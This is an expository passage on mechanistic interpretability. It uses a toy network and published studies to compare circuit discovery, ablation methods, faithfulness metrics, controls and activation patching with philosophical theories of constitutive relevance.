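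The algorithm assumes that variables are independent only where the true diagram makes them so. Deterministic systems often violate this assumption. In undisturbed runs of the toy network, *u*, *d*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *y* always have the same value. Knowing one value therefore reveals all the others, so every pair counts as independent given any third variable. If *y* stands for the phenomenon, the algorithm removes links until *y* has at most one neighbour. The order of the tests determines which unit that is, and it could be *c*.

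If every unit instead made occasional random errors of its own, the algorithm would, with enough data, link *y* to *k*, *d*, *a* and *b* but not to *c*. As with the regularity theory, the parts have to vary separately.

Even with random errors in the parts, a complete set of components still determines what the whole does. Casini and Baumgartner ran two benchmark tests in conditions otherwise as favourable to the algorithm as possible. They concluded that it did not recover constitutive relations often enough to justify the severe risk of false positives. Gebharter's proposal therefore looks unreliable in the cases he intended it for.

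### How hard minimal circuits are to find

Computer scientists studying neural networks have arrived at similar definitions. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a circuit C as a subset of the neurons in a multi-layer perceptron M. The circuit is sufficient on an input *x* if C(*x*) = M(*x*) when every neuron outside C is set to zero. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit.

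The work of Adolfi and colleagues closely parallels theories of constitution, though they do not draw the parallel themselves. If a circuit must work on both inputs, the toy network has two minimal sufficient circuits, {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*} and {*u*, *k*, *d*, *b*}. The no de-coupling theory gave the same two sets for the whole activity, and together they contain the five units that Harbecke's method selects. On the input 0 alone, however, a circuit with no units is sufficient, because a network with everything switched off also outputs 0.

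The main results show that such circuits are hard to find. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit must work on all inputs, the problem falls in a class they believe is harder still. Limiting the depth of the network does not make either problem tractable, and even approximate answers are hard to guarantee. Finding small necessary circuits is also NP-hard.

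These are worst-case results about perceptrons, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also point out that transformers contain perceptrons, so the results apply to searches for circuits of neurons within them.

A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though its other neurons may be superfluous. Finding one is easier than finding a minimal circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for doing so on a single input. They suggest that popular search methods, which remove components one at a time if the behaviour hardly changes, find quasi-minimal circuits rather than minimal ones. If so, a component's presence in the resulting circuit is weak evidence that it belongs there.

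### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four kinds of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They illustrate these with a six-unit network that takes binary inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and outputs *x*₂. The output is 1 if an odd number of units are on. Unit *v*₁ copies *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ copy *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ are on when the inputs differ, and *v*₆ is always off. Each example in the table meets its own requirement but not the one below it.

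| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer units | *v*₁ |

The third example shows the risk of counting a unit as a component because it belongs to some minimal sufficient circuit. Units *v*₂ and *v*₄ together give the right output only when the other units are removed, because in the intact network *v*₃ cancels *v*₂ and *v*₅ cancels *v*₄. Counting every member of every subset-minimal circuit would include five of the six units, although *v*₁ already carries the correct answer without the others.

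The trouble arises because adding units can break a working circuit. Unit *v*₁ gives the right output alone, but *v*₁ and *v*₂ together do not. A test of circuits is monotonic if any circuit containing a passing circuit also passes. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the test is monotonic, going through the components one at a time and removing each one if the circuit still passes without it always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

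Common tests of circuits in language models are not monotonic, so adding components to a circuit that passes can make it fail. On the task with Mary and John, adding the negative and backup heads to the naive circuit increased the gap between the circuit and the whole network from 0.1 to 0.46. A test that allowed a gap of up to 0.3 would pass the smaller circuit and fail the larger one.

Hadad and colleagues therefore construct a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the network's output in two situations:

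- for every input in a continuous range Z, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one;
- for every pattern of activity that the components outside the circuit can take on inputs in a range Z′.

The second requirement brings sufficiency closer to Harbecke's sense, because the circuit must work with many settings of the other components, not only when they are zero. The combined test is monotonic if Z′ includes Z and mixing activity from two inputs in Z′ always gives a pattern that some input in Z′ could produce. This last condition is demanding, and even the toy network fails it because no input turns *d* on and leaves *a* off.

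A blocking set shares at least one member with every working circuit, so blocking sets are the same as Adolfi and colleagues' necessary circuits. By another theorem, if the test is monotonic, a smallest set that overlaps every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. In the toy network, the minimal blocking sets are {*u*}, {*k*}, {*d*} and {*a*, *b*}, and the smallest sets that overlap all four are {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*} and {*u*, *k*, *d*, *b*}.

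Hadad and colleagues do not discuss constitution, but their theorem helps explain why the philosophical theories agree about this network. The regularity theory picks out minimal sets that guarantee the phenomenon, and the no de-coupling theory picks out minimal sets that overlap every way of stopping it. These sets are the same when adding units never breaks a circuit, but they may differ in networks where components cancel one another.

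To prove that a circuit passes, Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both to a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on how far their outputs can differ. They tested this on four small image networks, treating neurons or convolutional filters as the components. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a search that checked only sampled inputs took a quarter of a second and found circuits averaging 16 filters, but 46.5% of these stayed within the tolerance across the whole range of inputs. The certified circuits averaged 19 filters and all stayed within the tolerance, but each took about 50 minutes to find. Certifying a circuit against changes in the other components took about 90 minutes.

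The search for the smallest possible circuits considered only blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size but does not always find the circuit. Current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models, so researchers who study language models still have to rely on experiments with sampled prompts.

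## Experiments that remove a component

Ablating a component of a neural network is like disabling a neuron in a worm, except that the researcher has to replace the component's output with another number, because later layers need one as input. The choice of number can determine the result of the experiment.

### Four replacement values

Let *A*(*x*) be the output of component *A* on input *x*, and let *M*(*x*; *a*) be the network's output on *x* when a researcher sets the output of *A* to *a*. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual methods in roughly these terms. In the table, *X*′ is an input drawn at random from the task's dataset, independently of *x*, and E is an average over such draws.

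| Ablation | Output of the ablated network | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *M*(*x*; 0) | Does the behaviour need this component to output anything? |
| Mean | *M*(*x*; E[*A*(*X*′)]) | Does the behaviour need the output to differ from its average? |
| Resample | *M*(*x*; *A*(*X*′)) | Does the behaviour need the output to match this particular input? |
| Optimal | *M*(*x*; *a*\*) | How well could the network do if the output were the same for every input? |

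The optimal value *a*\* is the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = argmin*ₐ* E[*L*(*M*(*X*; *a*), *M*(*X*))]

Here *L* measures how far the ablated network's predictions are from those of the intact network. No formula gives *a*\* directly, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, estimates it by starting from the component's mean and adjusting that value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

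The toy network of seven units, whose output is *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*), shows how much depends on the choice. If *x* is equally often 0 and 1, ablating one unit changes *y* by these amounts on average:

| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *d* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *k* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* or *e* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

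Zero-ablating *k* makes the output 0 for every input. Mean and resample ablation change nothing, because *k* is 1 in every normal run and both methods replace it with 1. Whether *k* counts as part of the circuit so depends on the replacement value. Under the matching clause of the 2021 criterion, zero-ablating *k* would not be a proper inhibition experiment, because *k* is never 0 in a normal run.

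Optimal ablation fixes unit *d* at 1, and the network still gets every answer right because *a* and *b* also carry the input. The intact network does use *d*, but optimal ablation doesn't detect this because it tests only whether the network could answer correctly without the information in *d*.

### What else an ablation changes

Overwriting a head's output is close to an ideal intervention on that output. But researchers usually want to know about the part of the output that carries information about the task, and ablation is a fat-handed intervention on that part, meaning that it also changes other things. Li and Janson separate two effects of ablation. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input, and only this effect is evidence that the behaviour relied on the component's information. Spoofing inserts something new, which may lead later layers to treat the input as a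 different one, or may contradict what they receive from other components and put them into states that never occurred in training.

Zero ablation removes too much, since it also deletes the part of a component's output that is the same on every input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a neuron's default activity may be far from zero. They expect that replacing outputs with a constant will find most of the components that matter, along with many that have little to do with the task. For example, a neuron that detects the word "dog" may affect whether a model writes "is" or "are" after it, without revealing how the model handles grammar in general.

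Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, but the mean may be a value that the component never produces, as 0.5 is for *d*. Training did not shape how later layers respond to such a value. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical component that is irrelevant on the inputs being studied, but whose mean happens to raise a model's numerical estimates. Mean ablation would then seem to worsen estimates that were already too high and improve those that were too low.

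Resampling uses only values that the component produces, but takes them from a different input. If a researcher resamples a name mover head from a sentence whose answer is "John", the head raises the score of "John" in a sentence whose answer is "Mary". The model's task score then falls both because the head no longer raises the score of "Mary" and because it raises the score of "John".

Li and Janson estimated how large the problem is on the task with Mary and John by ablating the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. A replacement value chosen independently of the input cannot do less damage on average than the best constant, because the average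 damage across constants is never below the smallest. The other methods delete no more information about the input than optimal ablation does, so Li and Janson attribute all of their extra damage to spoofing, the misleading effect of the inserted value. By that reckoning, spoofing caused more than four-fifths of the damage from resampling a typical component.

### The case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2022, gives the main argument for resampling. It takes "this component doesn't matter" to mean that the behaviour does not depend on how the component's output varies with the input. The phrase can't mean that later layers ignore the output entirely, because replacing the output with huge numbers would wreck almost any network. Resampling tests directly for dependence on that variation, since it preserves the output's usual range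 of values and breaks only their connection to the current input.

The appendix adds an example in which the gentler methods mislead. A model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but it was trained with dropout, which switches units off at random, so it learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3 instead, a simple form of self-repair, so M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 leaves it on but sending the wrong signal, and performance falls.

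These arguments are compatible with Li and Janson's numbers, because the two methods support different inferences. If optimal ablation does damage, no constant can adequately replace the component, so the network must use the variation in the component's output. That is strong evidence for including it. If optimal ablation does no damage, the component may still belong, as *d* does. Resampling is better for excluding components, because it doesn't make an irrelevant component look relevant just for being on, and it readily does damage when a component is relevant. But even resampling cannot justify excluding a component that has a backup, such as *a* or *b*.

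Causal scrubbing extends resampling to whole explanations. The researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which features, and the algorithm replaces every activity that it can under that hypothesis. Suppose one unit supposedly computes whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The algorithm may then replace that unit's activity on (5, 6, 7) with its activity on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Activities that are unimportant under the hypothesis may come from any input. The algorithm makes all these replacements together, and the network should perform as before if the hypothesis is right.

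Few hypotheses did well. Redwood Research tested an account of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The broader versions preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the most specific preserved 72%. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the standard account preserved 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more routes raised this to 86%. One of the researchers later wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model.

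A high score is also less informative than a low one. Redwood Research points out that a hypothesis that omits the negative name mover heads can match or exceed the intact network's performance, even though those heads take part in the computation.

### One circuit, many scores

The details of the ablation also affect faithfulness scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had originally scored 87%. The original test replaced the outputs of excluded heads with their means over sentences containing three different names. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and found that:

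- ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score considerably, to a median well over 100% when they respected the circuit's token positions;
- resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation;
- ablating at every token position, rather than only those outside the circuit, also lowered the scores;
- using more sentences to compute the means raised the score;
- averaging the percentages for each prompt, instead of taking the percentage of the averages, raised it as well.

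The circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores varied widely, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

They trace part of the disagreement to an example much like unit *k*. Tracr is a program that compiles known algorithms into tiny transformers, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One such transformer computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit, but resampling leaves it intact. An earlier study counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three search algorithms, all based on resampling, failed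 to recover that circuit fully. All three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a task cannot be separated from the ablation used to study it. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also determine that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over other sentences with names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name it is. They are right about standing conditions like *k*, where the disagreement is about how to describe the phenomenon. But their conclusion doesn't explain the other variations. Nobody averages over more sentences in order to study a different phenomenon, so a score that changes for this reason is just less reliable.

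The replacement value matters less when the effect is large. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Zero-ablating them lowered performance by 40.6%, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3%. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a method using values chosen for each prompt all made the model return to ordinary addition every time.

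### States the network never enters

A replacement value from a unit's normal range can still create an abnormal state when combined with the values of other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the natural activities of two units fill a disc of radius *r*. One input puts the units at (*r*, 0) relative to the centre, and another puts them at (0, *r*). Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second input gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes. The matching clause does not prevent this, because it applies to the range of one activity at a time.

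In the toy network, any experiment that separates *d* from *a* creates a state that does not occur in normal runs, because the two always match there. Learning about a single part therefore often requires leaving the natural distribution, and the important question is whether the new state causes something that does not normally happen.

Setting a component to an unnatural value is often harmless. For example, setting the idle unit *c* to 100 has no effect because no other unit takes *c* as input. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, adding any vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 doesn't change the result, since *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. Grant and colleagues contrast this with interventions that activate a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on all natural inputs.

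In one constructed network, three units read four input values, and a positive total means "class A". The intervention takes an input from class B and adds the average difference between the two classes. This stimulates a component rather than removing it, but a removal could have the same side effect.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
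| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The answer changes to A in both cases, as a researcher would hope. But in the first case, unit 3 causes the change, and no natural input activates that unit. One of the four input values has also become negative, which never happens naturally. Anyone who looked only at the answers would take the result as confirmation of how the network recognises class A, and might add unit 3 to the circuit.

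In real models, Grant and colleagues found that three popular kinds of intervention all moved activity away from its natural distribution, but they did not show that this led to wrong conclusions. They suggest checking for units that become active only under intervention. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activity. In a small artificial test, this training reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy, though they caution that a shorter distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

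### Comparing with random removals

A drop in performance may have nothing to do with the component the researcher meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in an existing program. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's twelve heads through a matrix before adding them to the residual stream. The program zeroed a slice of the mixed output, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. On a word-copying task, the effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of correct ablation (*r* = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

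Even a correctly performed ablation needs controls, because removing almost any component may do some harm. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cut its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

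A single random set of heads is not enough of a control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) had used only one for an induction circuit in Pythia 1B. That draw moved the outcome measure from 4.05% to 36.05%, which made random heads look important, but eight further draws averaged 8.02%.

The control should also come from the same part of the network as the component being tested. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed all the layers of one type from a small model and found that removing the same number of random layers was far worse on average, partly because some random sets included critical early layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which ablated up to 512 heads, avoided this problem by matching the number of control heads to the number of ablated heads in each layer as far as possible.

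If ablating a set of components does more damage than ablating random sets, the set matters more than most, but it might matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating the circuits of other tasks. They used six tasks, five models and two automated search methods. When the components were attention heads and MLPs, ablating most circuits did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and composition. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits with one search method, and 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

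Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of heads and MLPs, but they varied greatly from one example to the next. With the first search method, the neurons in a task's overall circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLPs are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe it in general.

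A component can belong to a mechanism even if other mechanisms share it. Induction heads take part in several mechanisms, so a cross-task control would be biased against including them. The MLPs common to all six tasks may be components of each mechanism or standing conditions for all of them, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two.

### Perturbations of equal size

Random components differ from the chosen ones in how strongly they act on the residual stream, so ablating them may be a smaller disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control that disturbs the same place by the same amount. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of layer, called Mamba. Mean-ablating one of its blocks adds Δ = *x̄* − *x* to the residual stream, where *x* is the block's output and *x̄*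 its mean. The control shuffles the entries of Δ before adding it. The disturbance has the same length and enters at the same point, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The content effect is the difference in accuracy:

*C* = accuracy after the shuffled disturbance − accuracy after the real ablation

A positive *C* means that the block's content matters beyond the size of the disturbance.

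Across 50,000 images and the 12 blocks of the smallest model, the average *C* was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating the most harmful block to remove lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, so a standard analysis would call it the most important block. Shuffled disturbances of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Kousar and Zia conclude that the ranking of blocks mainly reflects where the network is fragile.

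The test does detect content in other models. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, seven of the twelve layers had significant content effects. In five of them, real ablation did more harm than the control, by up to 4.2 points. In the other two, the control did more harm. In the first layer, the control did 10.1 points of harm and real ablation did 1.4, possibly because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia checked for this in MambaVision by flipping signs at random instead of shuffling, which keeps every entry the same size, and got nearly the same average.

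They also tried resampling, which did more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none. They had expected this from the size of the disturbance alone. If a block's output varies around its mean with variance σ², mean ablation moves it by an average squared distance of σ². Resampling replaces it with an independent sample, which moves it by 2σ², a typical distance √2 times as long. Some of the damage that looks like spoofing may therefore result only from the larger disturbance.

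A block can compute something useful even when its content effect is near zero. MambaVision loses little accuracy when any one block is removed, which leaves little room for a content effect. Relative to the accuracy lost, its content effects were about as large as those of Swin-T, another attention model. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, whereas shuffled disturbances that stayed aligned across blocks lowered it by 7.8. So these blocks do compute something the network needs, although removing them one at a time barely reveals it.

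### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, which can impair a task just by making everything harder. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs the first task but not the second, and damage to another area does the reverse. A single dissociation might only mean that one task is easier to disrupt, but general damage cannot easily explain both results. Requiring a double dissociation also gives a principled reason to exclude the heart from a brain mechanism and the power supply from a network circuit, since stopping either impairs every task.

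*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studied two groups of attention heads, those that copy text word for word and those that copy meanings. It mean-ablated each group and tested the model on copying nonsense and on tasks such as translation and finding synonyms. The two functions separated more cleanly in Llama models than in the other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the meaning heads also damaged the copying of nonsense. In Pythia, removing the word-for-word heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, perhaps because Pythia was trained on much less text and had not yet separated the two functions.

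Larger parts of a network can also dissociate, meaning that damage to each one causes different symptoms. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged either attention or MLPs and scored the output for symptoms of language disorders. The overall severity was similar, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses after damage to MLPs and 56.8% after damage to attention. But models with damaged MLPs tended to write vague or formulaic text and lose track of the prompt, while damage to attention mostly affected fluency and the sounds of words.

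The scoring method can also make a dissociation appear. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right even when intact, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there, and any head that mattered for copying would have seemed specific to copying. Huang instead used log-probability, which can always fall further. By that measure, ablating the five heads hurt copying by 0.139 more than arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets produced at least as large a difference. In a larger repetition, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched it.

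A graded score does not fully solve the problem, because the two tasks still need a common scale. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated heads and layers one at a time to test whether language comprehension and production could be impaired separately. It controlled for severity by measuring how much each ablation changed the model's predictions overall. The paper still withdrew its index of dissociation for single components, because there was no basis for deciding how much loss of comprehension should count as equal to a given loss of production.

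## Experiments that copy a component's activity between runs

Ablation removes the information a component carries about the prompt, whereas activation patching replaces it with the information the component would carry about a different prompt. This lets a researcher change one piece of information at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component might make the model answer wrongly because the component helps it process English, or places in general. Copying in the component's activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark.

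### Two prompts and two directions

The method needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in a way that changes the answer. The researcher then:

1. runs the model on both prompts and records every component's activity;
2. runs it again on one prompt, overwriting one component's output with its value from the other;
3. lets the later layers compute as usual and measures how far the answer moves;
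4. repeats this for each component, or uses gradients to approximate the result when there are too many.

Copying clean activity into a corrupted run, called denoising, is a stimulation experiment that tests whether the component can restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into a clean run, called noising, is an inhibition experiment. It is a resample ablation in which the researcher chooses the prompt that supplies the replacement activity.

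Let *m* be any measure of the behaviour. The normalised effects are

denoising effect = (*m*_patched − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted)

noising effect = (*m*_clean − *m*_patched) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted)

In both cases, 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the answer all the way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the first formula with probabilities. In its example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. If copying back some clean activity raised it to 0.462, the effect would be (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.

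Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities. Components add to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up, whereas raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can be misleading too. If it is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a patch that damages the model until it gives both names equal logits produces a difference of 0, which counts as a denoising effect of 0.5. They therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately.

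A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads mostly signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Swapping the names in the opening clause changes that signal, but replacing both names without changing their order barely changes it, so patching these heads may then appear to have little effect.

### AND and OR arrangements

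In the toy network, *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*). Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. Patching a unit that varies with the input is then the same as switching it on or off by itself. So *d* has a denoising effect of 0, because *a* and *b* are still off in the corrupted run, and a noising effect of 1. Unit *u* has an effect of 1 in both directions, and the other five units have an effect of 0 in both.

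Heimersheim and Nanda explain such results with logic gates. The output needs *d* AND at least one of *a* and *b*, so corrupting *d* breaks it, but restoring *d* alone does not repair it. Units *a* and *b* form an OR. If an experimenter keeps *d* at 1 in both runs, copying the clean value of *a* into the corrupted run (denoising) restores the output, but copying its corrupted value into the clean run (noising) changes nothing because *b* is still on. Noising therefore finds the members of an AND, and denoising finds the members of an OR. When a network contains both gates, as here, even patching in both directions misses *a* and *b* unless the experimenter also changes other units.

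Denoising also tends to find only part of a circuit. A late component's activity in the clean run already reflects clean input from the components before it, so restoring that activity can make it unnecessary to restore theirs. Heimersheim and Nanda call the restored components a "cross-section" of the circuit. In the toy network, {*u*} and {*d*, *a*} are both cross-sections. Restoring either brings back the output, though neither is the whole circuit.

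They describe noising as a test of which activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think patching supports a weaker conclusion. An average effect shows that changing some components is sufficient to change the output, but not that those components are necessary for the behaviour on a given prompt, or that they are the only ones that could produce it. On their view, necessity is a counterfactual claim that requires a model of what else stays fixed. That seems too cautious for one component and one prompt, because the network's code provides such a model and the researcher can rerun the prompt. Their point about uniqueness is better. Both *u* and *d* are necessary for the toy network's output, so showing that one is necessary does not show that it is *the* mechanism.

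### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mueller and colleagues treat patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Let *Z*(*x*) be the value that a component takes on input *x*, and let *Y*(*x*, *z*) be the output on *x* when a researcher fixes that component at *z*. If the input changes from *x* to *x*′, then:

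- **Total effect:** *Y*(*x*′, *Z*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*)). Everything changes.
- **Direct effect:** *Y*(*x*′, *Z*(*x*)) − *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*)). The input changes, but the component keeps its old value.
- **Indirect effect:** *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*′)) − *Y*(*x*, *Z*(*x*)). The input stays the same, but the component takes its new value.

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. In a linear network, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so a researcher can calculate what share of the input's influence passes through a component. The toy network is not linear, and when its input changes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 1 but the direct and indirect effects for *d* are both 0. When the input changes from 1 to 0, all three effects are −1. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect in the same direction minus the indirect effect in the reverse direction, here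 1 = 0 − (−1). The share of the influence that passes through *d* is either none or all of it, depending on which input the researcher starts from. This limits how far mediation analysis can treat causal betweenness as a matter of degree.

Interpretability researchers use "direct" and "indirect" in a second sense, for routes from the component to the output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by swapping its contribution to the residual stream just before the final rescaling step, so that no later layer processes the change. The indirect effect is the total effect of patching the component minus this direct effect. In GPT-2 small, name mover heads affect the output mostly directly, while S-inhibition heads affect it mainly indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend.

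### Isolating a route

Patching a component normally affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the researcher runs the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, holds the other heads at their clean values, and records what the receiver computes. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again with the receiver set to that recorded value and measures the model's answer.

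Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that only path patching can distinguish. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Patching A or B as a whole can give the same results in both cases, but patching the direct route from A to the output changes the output only in the second.

The result depends on whether the researcher holds the other heads fixed. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) lets them respond, so its score for a pair of heads includes any influence the sender has on the receiver through heads in between. The paper acknowledges that a high score does not establish direct communication. A high score is evidence that the receiver mediates the sender's influence, but not that the connection between them belongs in the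 circuit diagram.

The two directions of patching also give different results for routes. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring two routes in a corrupted run (denoising), from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to bring back "Prize", but these routes are only a cross-section of the circuit. If the researcher instead corrupts every route in a clean run except a chosen few (noising), keeping "Prize" also requires the route from the head to the neuron, so this test identifies all three connections.

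### Does patching test for constitution?

The procedures correspond closely to the clauses of matched interlevel experiments, the 2021 criterion of Craver, Glennan and Povich.

| Clause | Counterpart in patching | Does a typical study satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Copy corrupted activity into a clean run | If it patches in this direction |
| Stimulation | Copy clean activity into a corrupted run | If it patches in this direction |
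| Detection | Compare the component's activity in the two unaltered runs | Usually only by implication |
| Matching | Copy values that the component takes in ordinary runs | For whole components, though not always for combinations of them |

Copying a component's value between runs cannot change anything if the value is the same in both. Any effect therefore shows that the component responded to the difference between the prompts and that this response changed the output. Recording and ablating the component in separate experiments does not establish this. Baumgartner and Casini's component Φ seemed to pass every test on average, but it carried none of the input's influence, so patching it would have no effect on any prompt. If constitutive relevance is causal betweenness, patching tests for it more directly than experiments on worms do.

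In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which a comment or name either agreed with the code or contradicted it, for instance by saying "odd" where the code tested for even numbers. They copied activity between matching versions in both directions, in four language models. This is ordinary practice, and it covers the inhibition, stimulation and matching parts of the criterion. But they patched the whole residual stream at one layer and token, which shows where the information is at each stage but not which head or MLP put it there. They present the results as a way to narrow the search for later work such as path patching.

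Many studies patch in only one direction. Causal tracing, the method in the Space Needle example, only restores activity.

Like other resampling, patching in either direction does not detect standing conditions such as *k*. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an advantage. For instance, patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden does not detect whatever makes the model answer with a country. This is appropriate for studying why the model produces Germany rather than America, but not for studying how it produces the whole answer.

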